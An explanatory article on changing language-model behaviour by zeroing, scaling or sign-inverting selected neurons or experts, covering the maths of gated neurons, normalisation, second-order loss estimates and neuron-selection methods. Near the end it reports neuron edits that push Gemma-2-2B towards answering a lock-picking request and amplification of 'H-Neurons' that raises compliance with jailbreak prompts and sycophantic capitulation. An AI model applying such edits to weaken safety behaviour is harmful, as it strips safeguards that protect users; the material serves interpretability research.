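# Zeroing, scaling up, scaling down and sign-inverting selected neurons or experts to change a model's behaviour

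## The four edits and the units they act on

Zeroing, scaling down, scaling up and sign inversion are four ways of changing a trained language model without further training. Each multiplies the output of a few selected units by a fixed number. A unit is a single neuron or, in models that have them, a whole expert (a block of neurons that runs only for some inputs). The usual aim is to weaken or strengthen one behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to act on a model's internals, lists reducing language confusion and making the model run faster among the uses of zeroing and replacing units.

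### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. They alternate with feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons and process each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a token a higher score and makes the model more likely to produce it next.

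Because layers only add to the stream, an edit can remove or double one contribution without directly changing the others. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts billions of candidate links between components that write to the stream and components that read from it, so the edit can change the input of many later components.

A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters a layer, so greatly enlarging one contribution shrinks all the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as little more than multiplication by a single number for a fixed input, and leaves it out of the equations. That works well for an unedited model but is less safe for a large edit, because the edit changes the number.

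### Neurons

A feed-forward layer is itself a sum. Each neuron produces one number per token, its activation, and adds to the stream a fixed vector multiplied by that number. This fixed vector, the neuron's output vector, is one column of a weight matrix called the down projection. With a for activations and w for output vectors, a layer of n neurons adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The activations depend on the text, while the output vectors stay the same for every input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum to work out how one neuron affects the next word. A word becomes more likely if the activation times the output vector points in the same direction as the word's own vector, and less likely if it points in the opposite direction. One output vector in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from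 2019, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

Few neurons are that easy to interpret. Graduate students who looked through the words most promoted by a sample of GPT-2's output vectors could fit about 37% of those words to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. Work on newer models is more encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest.

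Most current models use a gated neuron, the SwiGLU type that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed. It has two sets of input weights where the older kind had one. The gate weights and the up weights each take a weighted sum of the stream, which gives two numbers, g and u, and the activation is

a = Swish(g) × u

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is on, and the up weights determine how strongly it acts and with which sign. In Shazeer's tests, models with this design predicted text better than models of equal size with the older one, but Shazeer did not explain why.

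The sign of a neuron's activation matters a good deal for these edits. A classic ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, while a gated neuron can also subtract it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate was open and the up value was negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output vector points away from the name, so it promotes "John" through negative activations.

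### Experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, the experts, in place of one large one, together with a router. For each token the router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and gives each a weight r. The layer adds the weighted outputs of those few:

r₁E₁ + r₂E₂ + … + rₖEₖ

Each expert's output E is again a sum of activations times output vectors. Multiplying an expert's output by some number therefore multiplies every neuron's contribution by that number, which makes an expert a coarse unit. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the chosen experts supply 4,096 neurons per token in each layer (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*), and a shared expert also runs on every token. The router can also keep picking an expert whose output is now zero, a problem that neurons don't have.

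### One multiplier, four edits

Call the multiplier m. An edited neuron adds m × a × w where it used to add a × w, and the four edits are stretches or points of a single number line:

sign inversion (m < 0) — zeroing (m = 0) — scaling down (0 < m < 1) — unchanged (m = 1) — scaling up (m > 1)

Researchers also speak of stripping or ablating a unit (zeroing), suppressing it (scaling down) and amplifying it (scaling up).

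A hypothetical neuron promotes French words. At one token in a French sentence its activation is 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the score of "bonjour", so the unedited neuron adds 1.2. Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, this multiplies the odds of "bonjour" against a word the neuron does not affect by about 3.3. If we ignore later layers and normalisation, the edits have the following effects.

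| m | Edit | Vector added | Effect on the score of "bonjour" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | sign inversion | −3w | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | zeroing | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | scaling down | 1.5w | +0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | none | 3w | +1.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | scaling up | 6w | +2.4 | 11 |

Zeroing removes one source of support for French, but the model may still output "bonjour" because other neurons support it. Inversion pushes the model away from French, but only where the neuron used to push towards it. At an English token where the neuron's activation is zero, no value of m has any effect.

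An edit changes the stream by (m − 1) × a × w relative to the unedited model. Halving a neuron's output changes the stream by half the neuron's original contribution, zeroing it by the full contribution, and inverting it at m = −1 by twice the contribution. If inversion has a stronger effect than zeroing, this may therefore show only that a larger change has a larger effect, unless the experimenters also tested other values of m.

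Each edit is named for what it does to a unit's contribution, but the model's behaviour may not change in the same direction. For example, doubling a neuron's negative activation further suppresses the words that the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which may remove information from the residual stream. Zeroing such a neuron would leave that information in place.

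### Editing the weights and scaling at runtime

There are two places to apply m. One is the neuron's column of the down projection: multiply it once, save the file, and the change holds for every input from then on. This is a static edit. The other is the activation, which a few lines of code can multiply each time the model runs. For neuron i the layer's output is then

weights edited: a₁w₁ + … + aᵢ(m wᵢ) + … + aₙwₙ

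activation edited: a₁w₁ + … + (m aᵢ)wᵢ + … + aₙwₙ

The lines are equal for any value of aᵢ, so apart from rounding, they give the same result at every token of every text, and later layers are unchanged too. A multiplier on the gate weights has no such simple equivalent, because Swish is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues class scaling as a form of "inference-time activation control", and much of the experimental work is done at runtime, where an edit is easy to switch off. The results of that work are also evidence about static edits, because the two are algebraically equivalent.

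That holds only while the factor stays constant. An experimenter might scale a neuron only at the last token of the prompt, or only while the model writes its answer. A static edit would also scale the neuron at the prompt's other tokens, and attention passes information from those tokens to the answer. Edits whose targets change with the input have no static counterpart either. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. But a neuron that is weak at one token may be strong at the next, so this result doesn't show that 92% of the neurons could be deleted from the model file.

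Replacing an activation with a set value can switch on a silent neuron, which scaling up cannot do because any multiple of zero is zero. Geva and colleagues set the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons that promote harmless words to 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

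### Steering vectors and fine-tuning

Fixing an activation in this way is similar to adding a steering vector, a set vector that researchers add to the stream whatever the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", and multiplying the neuron's activation keeps that gating. A website, the *Neuron Persona Library*, illustrates steering without it. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, researchers took the output vector, rescaled it to between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the stream, added or subtracted it, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, by an AI judge's count, the model presented itself as someone or something other than an AI. One reply was "I am a smallpox virus." Multiplying the same neurons' activations would have had no effect wherever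 the neurons were inactive on that question. Subtracting a neuron's vector everywhere also differs from sign inversion, which subtracts the vector in proportion to the neuron's activation.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error on a set of examples. It can change the direction of a neuron's output vector or which texts activate the neuron. Multiplying the neuron's column of the down projection by m leaves its input weights unchanged and can only lengthen, shorten, reverse or zero its output vector. This edit requires no training steps, though finding the right neurons may well require data. Dividing the column by m undoes the edit unless m is zero, in which case restoring the column requires a copy of the original.

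### What an edit can lead to

An edit may change the target behaviour, ideally in the intended direction. It may also damage other abilities, such as arithmetic or prose writing. Or it may have no measurable effect, because the unit was inactive on the relevant inputs or because other parts of the model do the same job. A change in the target behaviour often comes with damage elsewhere, as in the GPT-2 experiment, where toxicity fell and perplexity rose. Testing an edit therefore requires at least one measurement of the target behaviour and one of something the edit was supposed to leave alone. Barez and colleagues warn that even when researchers have confirmed a mechanism's causal role, it may not give them reliable control over the behaviour.

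## What a multiplier does at each place in the weights

An edit could multiply any of a gated neuron's three sets of weights: the gate weights (which give g), the up weights (which give u) or the output vector w. At one token the neuron contributes

Swish(g) × u × w

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that many papers call SiLU. The edits described so far multiply w. Multiplying the up weights instead gives exactly the same edit, but multiplying the gate weights gives a different neuron.

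### The up weights and the output vector

u is a plain weighted sum, so multiplying the up weights by m multiplies both u and the neuron's whole contribution by m. Multiplying both the up weights and the output vector by m multiplies the contribution by m². Scaling both by 0.5 therefore reduces the contribution to a quarter rather than half, and negating both leaves it unchanged.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list this sign symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying a neuron's up weights by c and dividing its output vector by c leaves its contribution unchanged for every input. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), each neuron can have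 its own nonzero factor, positive or negative.

The sign of an output vector therefore means nothing by itself. For example, a Llama neuron in Shone and Dunlap promotes "John" through negative activations. If its up weights and output vector were both negated, it would point towards "John" and fire positively, and the model would behave exactly as before. So a neuron can only be called "inverted" relative to the original neuron.

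The length of an output vector is arbitrary in the same way, since a long output vector can go with small up weights. Under the rescaling in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, the gradients of the up weights and of the output vector (how fast the loss changes as each one changes) scale in opposite directions. If we choose which neurons to edit by ranking them on either gradient alone, the ranking depends partly on how training happened to divide the scale between the two. Ranking by the activation multiplied by its own gradient avoids this, because the factor c in one cancels the 1/c in the other.

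A multiplier on w also acts on everything the neuron does. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Doubling a neuron to strengthen its effect at the positive extreme doubles its effect at the negative extreme as well. The gate and up values can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show these separately because their functions can differ a good deal.

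Inversion has a further effect when a neuron's up weights and output vector lie along the same line. If they point the same way, the neuron adds more of a direction already in the stream, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite ways, it removes some of that direction, which they call depletion. Across 12 models, they found mostly enrichment in the early-middle layers and a drift towards depletion in the later ones. Negating w turns one kind into the other, so an inverted enrichment neuron removes some of the direction it used to reinforce, and vice versa.

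### The gate weights

Swish is nonlinear, so multiplying the gate weights by a factor does not multiply the gate value by the same factor. When g = 2, the gate value is 1.76. Doubling the gate weights raises it to 3.93, or 2.2 times the original. Halving them lowers it to 0.73, or 42% of the original. Negating them gives −0.24, whereas inverting the gate value itself would give −1.76. The table also includes two tokens at which the unedited neuron's gate is closed or nearly closed.

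| Edit | Gate value where g = 2 | where g = −2 | where g = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.76 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| gate weights × 2 | 3.93 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| gate weights × −1 | −0.24 | 1.76 | 4.97 |
| up weights or output vector × −1 (equivalent gate value) | −1.76 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Negating the gate weights nearly silences the neuron where it used to fire and makes it fire where it used to be silent. At g = −5, the gate value becomes about 150 times as large. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with an imaginary neuron whose gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, and whose up weights and output vector both stand for the word "review". When a verb is likely and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron adds support for "review". Negating its output vector would make it remove support for "review" in those contexts, while negating its gate weights would have the unintended effect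 of adding support for "review" where a verb is *not* expected.

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) traces the difference to a property called homogeneity. A function is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Swish is not, so no change to the other weights can make up for a rescaled gate. As the factor on the gate weights grows, Swish behaves more like a hard switch, and the small negative values it gives when the gate is closed disappear. Those values are not always negligible, since Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which a weakly negative gate clearly matters and makes the neuron do the reverse of what it does when the gate is open.

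Zero is the exception. Swish(0) = 0, so zeroing the gate weights, the up weights or the output vector removes the neuron equally well.

The older ReLU neuron has only one set of input weights. They produce a number z, and the neuron contributes max(0, z) × w, where w is its output vector. ReLU is positively homogeneous, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses this fact. A positive multiplier therefore has the same effect on either side of a ReLU neuron, but a negative one does not. If z is 2 at one token and −2 at another, negating the output vector makes the neuron contribute −2w at the first token and nothing at the second, whereas negating the input weights makes it contribute nothing at the first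 and 2w at the second. In a gated neuron, negating the up weights flips the sign of the contribution, just as negating the output vector does.

The simplest choice when editing a model file is to multiply the neuron's column of the down projection, which works for both kinds of neuron. If the model has a bias (a constant added to a weighted sum) in its up projection, an edit to the up weights has to multiply the bias too, while an edit to the down-projection column can ignore it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, apply trained multipliers to this column and fold them into the stored weights, so the finished model runs no slower. They also prove that positive multipliers don't change the set of directions in which the layer can write. The same argument covers negative multipliers, because a column and its negative lie on the same line. Zeroing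 can only remove directions, so none of the four edits can make a layer write something that its neurons could not already write in some combination.

### How normalisation limits large multipliers

A two-dimensional example shows how the normalisation step before each layer changes the effect of a multiplier m. Suppose the rest of the stream is (10, 0) and the neuron adds (0, 2m), so the unedited neuron (m = 1) adds (0, 2). The next layer receives the sum, (10, 2m), divided by its length, √(100 + 4m²).

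| m | Neuron's share | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Between −1 and 1 the neuron's share is almost proportional to m, so normalisation does little to weaken the effect of zeroing, halving or inverting a neuron of this size. It weakens amplification much more. At m = 10 the neuron's contribution is ten times as large, but its share is only 4.6 times as large, and the rest of the stream has shrunk to less than half its former share. No multiplier can push the neuron's share past 1, so past a certain point a larger multiplier adds little of what the neuron writes and mostly shrinks the share of everything else.

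The residual stream keeps the enlarged contribution, because normalisation rescales only the copy that each layer reads. In the copies that all later layers read, the other contributions are scaled down. These layers still add outputs of roughly ordinary size, but the stream's norm is now much larger, so their outputs have less effect on the final result.

The example assumes that the neuron writes at a right angle to the rest of the stream. If it wrote along the same line, (2m, 0), the next layer would receive (1, 0) for every m above −5, so the edit would have no effect on that layer. Real neurons fall between these two cases.

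Normalisation can also undo a reduction. A Transformer Circuits Thread article on SoLU, an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret, gives evidence that SoLU shrinks some features and that a later normalisation step restores their size. Something similar can happen in Google's Gemma 2 models, which normalise the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream. Halving every neuron in such a layer would change almost nothing, and halving a single neuron slightly increases the contribution of all the others.

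### A second-order estimate

To compare the four edits on one scale, let the loss be any number that ought to be low, such as the error in predicting text or the probability of an unwanted answer. Treat it as a function of a single neuron's multiplier and expand it around m = 1, where the model is unedited:

change in loss ≈ G(m − 1) + H(m − 1)²/2

In this approximation, G is the slope of the loss at m = 1, and H is its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. If G is positive, the neuron is increasing the loss, so turning it down should help at first. If H is positive, the loss curves upwards, so any change in m, up or down, also adds an amount to the loss that grows with the square of the change.

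By the chain rule, G equals the neuron's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over tokens (or averaged, if the loss is an average). One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute G for every neuron in the model. The rescaling symmetry leaves this product of activation and gradient unchanged.

When G = 0, training has already set the neuron to its best value for this loss. Zeroing and doubling each move the multiplier one unit away from m = 1 and raise the loss by H/2. Inverting moves it two units and raises the loss by 2H, four times as much. Halving raises the loss by H/8, a quarter as much as zeroing. On text that resembles the training data, G should be close to zero for most neurons, so these ratios are a reasonable first guess at the side effects of each edit.

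An edit can improve a behaviour only if G is nonzero for that behaviour. The table uses H = 0.5 and three values of G.

| Edit | m | G = 0 | G = 0.4 | G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubling | 2 | +0.25 | +0.65 | +1.45 |
| halving | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.54 |
| zeroing | 0 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.95 |
| inverting | −1 | +1.00 | +0.20 | −1.40 |
| best m | 1 − G/H | 0 (m = 1) | −0.16 (m = 0.2) | −1.44 (m = −1.4) |

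With G = 0.4 the neuron does mild harm. The best multiplier is 0.2, zeroing is nearly as good, and inverting overshoots, leaving the model worse than it was originally. With G = 1.2 the neuron does so much harm that inverting it gains 0.45 more than zeroing it.

The crossover is easy to find. Zeroing changes the loss by −G + H/2 and inverting changes it by −2G + 2H. The second is lower only when

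G > 1.5H

Zeroing improves on the unedited model when G > H/2, and inverting does so when G > H. When G is between H and 1.5H, inverting helps, but zeroing helps more. An experimenter who tried only inversion in that range would see the behaviour improve and could easily conclude that the improvement depended on flipping the sign.

The analysis so far covers a single loss, but an edit also has side effects. Suppose a neuron has G = 1.2 and H = 0.5 on the target, and G = 0 and H = 0.5 on ordinary text. Inverting it lowers the target loss by 1.40, while zeroing it lowers that loss by 0.95. But inverting also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.00, compared with 0.25 for zeroing. If both losses count equally, inverting lowers the total by 0.40 and zeroing lowers it by 0.70. Adding the second loss raises H without raising G, which moves the neuron below the threshold. Inversion therefore looks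 best for neurons that matter a lot to the unwanted behaviour and very little to anything else, and such neurons are presumably rare.

If G is negative, the neuron is helping, and the same formula gives a multiplier above 1, which means scaling up. With G = −0.4 and H = 0.5, the best multiplier is 1.8. If H is zero or negative, the formula gives no best multiplier and predicts that ever larger steps are better, which is a reason to distrust it there.

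### Optimal Brain Damage and its descendants

Both terms of the estimate come from early work on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit a coefficient, equivalent to the multiplier m, that is 0 when the unit is absent and 1 when it works normally. Testing every unit by removing it would have taken a full pass through the training data for each one, so they took the slope of the error at 1 and assumed it stayed the same down to 0. This amounts to using G alone.

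Mozer and Smolensky found a weakness in scoring a unit's importance by the slope of the error. In one small network, one hidden unit had learned a rule that covered fifteen cases and another had learned an exception that covered one. With the usual squared error, the rule unit scored slightly lower than the exception unit, 0.029 against 0.033. The slope of the squared error goes to zero as the network's answers approach the right ones, even if removing the unit would ruin those answers. They switched to the absolute error, whose slope does not fade, and the scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

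*Optimal Brain Damage* by Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) keeps the curvature instead. It expands the error of a trained network in a Taylor series and makes three assumptions: training has reached a minimum, so the slope is zero; the error is close to quadratic, so higher terms are negligible; and the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one. Each weight then gets a score, which is half the curvature of the error with respect to that weight, times the weight squared. In terms of multipliers, this score is H/2, the estimated increase in error from zeroing the weight when G = 0. The paper also mentions shrinking low-scoring weights as an alternative to deleting them.

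Their test network read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. The predicted error matched the actual error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%, but not beyond that. With retraining they could delete around 60% with little harm to performance, but an edit that only multiplies weights doesn't include retraining. The choice of loss also matters. When they cut a whole layer out of an earlier network, its squared error on new digits rose by half, yet it classified slightly more of them correctly.

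*Supernodes and Halos* (2026) applies the same reasoning to feed-forward neurons in language models. It drops the slope, as Le Cun and colleagues did, and approximates the curvature with squared gradients. A neuron's score then amounts to its activation times the gradient, squared at each token and averaged over tokens. The squares cannot cancel, so a neuron that helps on half the tokens and hurts on the other half gets a high score even though its G is zero.

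Whether G can be dropped depends on the data. *Less is MoE* (2026), which covers removing experts from specialised models, notes that slope-based and curvature-based scores agree when the model is at an optimum on its training data, and disagree when it is away from that optimum or the data come from another domain. Someone removing a behaviour is nearly always in the second situation, because the loss that measures the behaviour is not the one that training minimised. G is therefore the more interesting term for changing behaviour, even though pruning methods can ignore it and still do well.

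### Where the estimate breaks

The two-dimensional example shows one way this linear estimate can fail. At m = 1, the neuron's share of the normalised stream rises by 0.19 per unit of m. Extending that slope to m = 10 predicts a rise of 1.70, but the actual rise is 0.70. For an inversion, it predicts a fall of 0.38, and the actual fall is 0.39. So the slope predicts the effect of turning a neuron down or flipping it fairly well, but it is a poor guide to strong amplification. Multipliers chosen by training can stay very close to 1, where the slope should be reliable. Those that Yao and colleagues obtained for attention outputs in GPT-2 Large all lay between 0.94 and 1.06.

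An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, measured the error. After "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model scored "Austin" about 6 points above "Sacramento". The experimenter ran the same sentence with San Francisco in place of Dallas and copied the activations of some layer 19 neurons into the Dallas sentence, choosing the neurons by their change in activation times the gradient. Copying an activation is equivalent to multiplying the old one, at that token, by the ratio of new to old, so the first term of the estimate applies. That term predicted a shift of 7.70 points towards "Sacramento", but the measured shift was 5.71, so the prediction was about 35% too high. In further runs, the predictions were accurate for small numbers of neurons and too high for large ones, and enlarging the copied differences beyond their natural size brought no further gain.

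In another test on the same model, opposite changes to the same neurons had unequal effects. Given a request about picking a lock, the model tended to repeat the question. Changing 100 high-scoring neurons moved it 11.06 points towards answering, while changing 100 random neurons moved it 0.05. Applying the same 100 changes with the opposite sign moved it 23.13 points the other way. If the response were linear, the two shifts would be equal in size, so the effect of boosting these neurons was a poor guide to the effect of reversing them. A quadratic fitted to both shifts has a slope of 17.1 at the starting point. Using that slope alone would overpredict the forward shift by more than half and underpredict the reverse one. Activation times gradient was very good at finding neurons that mattered here, but much less good at predicting how much they mattered.

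Editing several neurons at once brings in a term for each pair. For neurons i and j, the estimate gains

Hᵢⱼ(mᵢ − 1)(mⱼ − 1)

If two neurons each have G = 0 and H = 0.5, zeroing either one alone raises the loss by 0.25. If the term between them, Hᵢⱼ, is zero, zeroing both raises the loss by 0.50. If Hᵢⱼ = 0.5, the increase is 1.00, as when each neuron can partly stand in for the other. If Hᵢⱼ = −0.5, the loss doesn't change, as when the two had been cancelling each other out. An edit to 100 neurons involves 100 individual curvatures and 4,950 pair terms. Le Cun and colleagues left out the pair terms because there were too many to compute practically, and gave this omission as one reason their predictions failed beyond 30%. Hassibi and Stork objected to that simplification in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor method, Optimal Brain Surgeon.

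*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) explains that editing only a few weights does not by itself make the higher-order terms small, because two weights with small scores can have a large joint effect and two with large scores can be partly redundant. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) argues informally that the slope dominates while little is removed, the curvature becomes comparably important as more is removed, and at the extreme even third-order terms matter. That seems right whenever G is not zero, but at an optimum the slope is zero, so the curvature matters from the first deletion.

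Later layers can also compensate for a change. The derivatives account for this when the change is very small, but they are measured with the neuron still in place, so they don't reflect any backup that starts working only once the neuron is gone.

A few runs of the model can replace the derivatives and also test the formula. Suppose the loss is 1.85 at m = 0, 2.00 at m = 1 and 2.65 at m = 2. Half the difference between the outer values gives G = 0.4, and their sum minus twice the middle value gives H = 0.5. The formula then predicts a loss of 2.20 at m = −1. If a fourth run at m = −1 gives a loss far from 2.20, the loss is not quadratic over that range, and the effect of inverting that neuron can only be measured directly.

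## Choosing the units: neurons that predict a behaviour and neurons that cause it

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so editing a few dozen of them requires a way to choose which. One approach is to look for neurons whose activity rises and falls with the behaviour. Another is to estimate how much the behaviour would change if a neuron's activation changed. The two approaches can pick different neurons, and only the second is directly relevant to what an edit will do.

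### Knowledge neurons and integrated gradients

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons behind single facts. They worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks, and gave it sentences in which the missing word was the fact. Let P(v) be the probability of the right word when the experimenter sets one neuron's activation to v, and let a be the neuron's normal activation. In the 2021 preprint of the paper, the neuron's score is

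score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Integrated gradients raises the neuron's activation step by step from 0 to a and adds up the slope of P along the way. Here α is the multiplier m. Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron.

The slope at m = 1 can badly underestimate this loss. Suppose the log-odds of the right word are 4m − 1. The probability is then 0.27 at m = 0, 0.95 at m = 1 and 0.999 at m = 2. The slope at m = 1 is 0.18, which gives an estimated loss of 0.18 from zeroing the neuron, but zeroing it actually lowers the probability by 0.68. Integrated gradients gives the correct loss, but its score covers only m from 0 to 1, so it doesn't measure the effect of doubling the neuron, which here raises the probability by just 0.05.

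Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a threshold and recurred across different wordings of the same fact. They then zeroed and doubled them. According to Synced (2021), a news site that covered the preprint, zeroing lowered the probability of the right word by 37.03% on average and doubling raised it by 46.42%. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because general damage to the model could explain the fall but hardly the rise. The fall is also partly a result of the selection method, since the neurons were chosen by the effect of zeroing them, and zeroing them again on the same prompts will lower the probability. If the percentages are relative, a 46% rise takes a probability of 0.10 only to about 0.15, which may leave another word more probable.

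### Differences in mean activation

Integrated gradients needs several forward and backward passes for every prompt. A cheaper method needs only forward passes, on one set of prompts that produces the behaviour and another that does not:

dᵢ = (mean activation of neuron i with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

For experts, the nearest equivalent is how often the router picks each one.

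*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found activation differences crucial for locating neurons tied to particular knowledge in models that handle images as well as text. Suppressing the neurons chosen by an earlier selection method left the model's other knowledge most intact, but it also affected the target knowledge less. Small side effects may therefore mean only that the chosen neurons have little influence on the model.

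Comparing neurons by their raw difference in activation can also mislead, because it ignores the length of each neuron's output vector. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 4 on flattering answers and 1 on candid ones, and its output vector has length 0.1. Neuron B averages 0.6 and 0.1, and its output vector has length 2. A has the larger difference in activation, 3 against 0.5, but B's contribution to the residual stream changes by 1.0 and A's by only 0.3. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before comparing corrects for this.

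### H-Neurons: a sparse classifier

Ranking neurons one at a time can select many near-duplicates. An alternative is to train a sparse classifier on all the neurons together to predict the behaviour from as few of them as possible. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one in *H-Neurons* to look for neurons associated with hallucination, meaning plausible but false output.

They put trivia questions to six models, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the tokens that held the answer itself. For each neuron they computed the size of its contribution relative to the output of its whole layer,

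cᵢ = |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖ / ‖a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ‖

and averaged it over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the others. The classifier gives each of the model's N neurons a weight θ and estimates the probability of a hallucination as

p = σ(θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_N c_N)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_N|), that drives most of the weights to exactly zero. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. True answers and all the surrounding words counted as negative, so a neuron that fires on any answer at all gains nothing. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

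The table gives the share of neurons selected and the accuracy of the resulting classifier, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. The last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | H-Neurons | Trivia questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
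| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

H-Neurons beat random neurons in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they did worse than chance. In that model, 0.002% is about nine neurons. In Mistral-7B, which has the same total number of neurons, the method selected about 160. The size of the set therefore depends heavily on the model and on λ, so treating it as a count of the neurons "responsible" for hallucination would be unwise.

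The classifiers also worked on the base models, which had not had instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). In most of the models, tuning changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the H-Neurons arise in pretraining.

### Scaling the H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They suspected that a model hallucinates because it tries too hard to satisfy the user, so they measured four kinds of compliance:

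- **False premises:** how often the model answers a question such as one about cats' feathers without correcting it.
- **Misleading context:** how often it adopts a false statement in the prompt.
- **Doubt from the user:** how often it abandons a correct answer after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- **Harmful requests:** how often it gives harmful information when a forbidden question comes with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safety training.

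Compliance generally rose with the multiplier on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If compliance is measured in per cent, that is a rise of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points between m = 0 and m = 3. However, some models' compliance dipped at intermediate multipliers on false premises and harmful requests, and Gemma-3-4B's tendency to give way to a doubting user rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggested that strong amplification may push the model's internal state outside the range that occurred in training.

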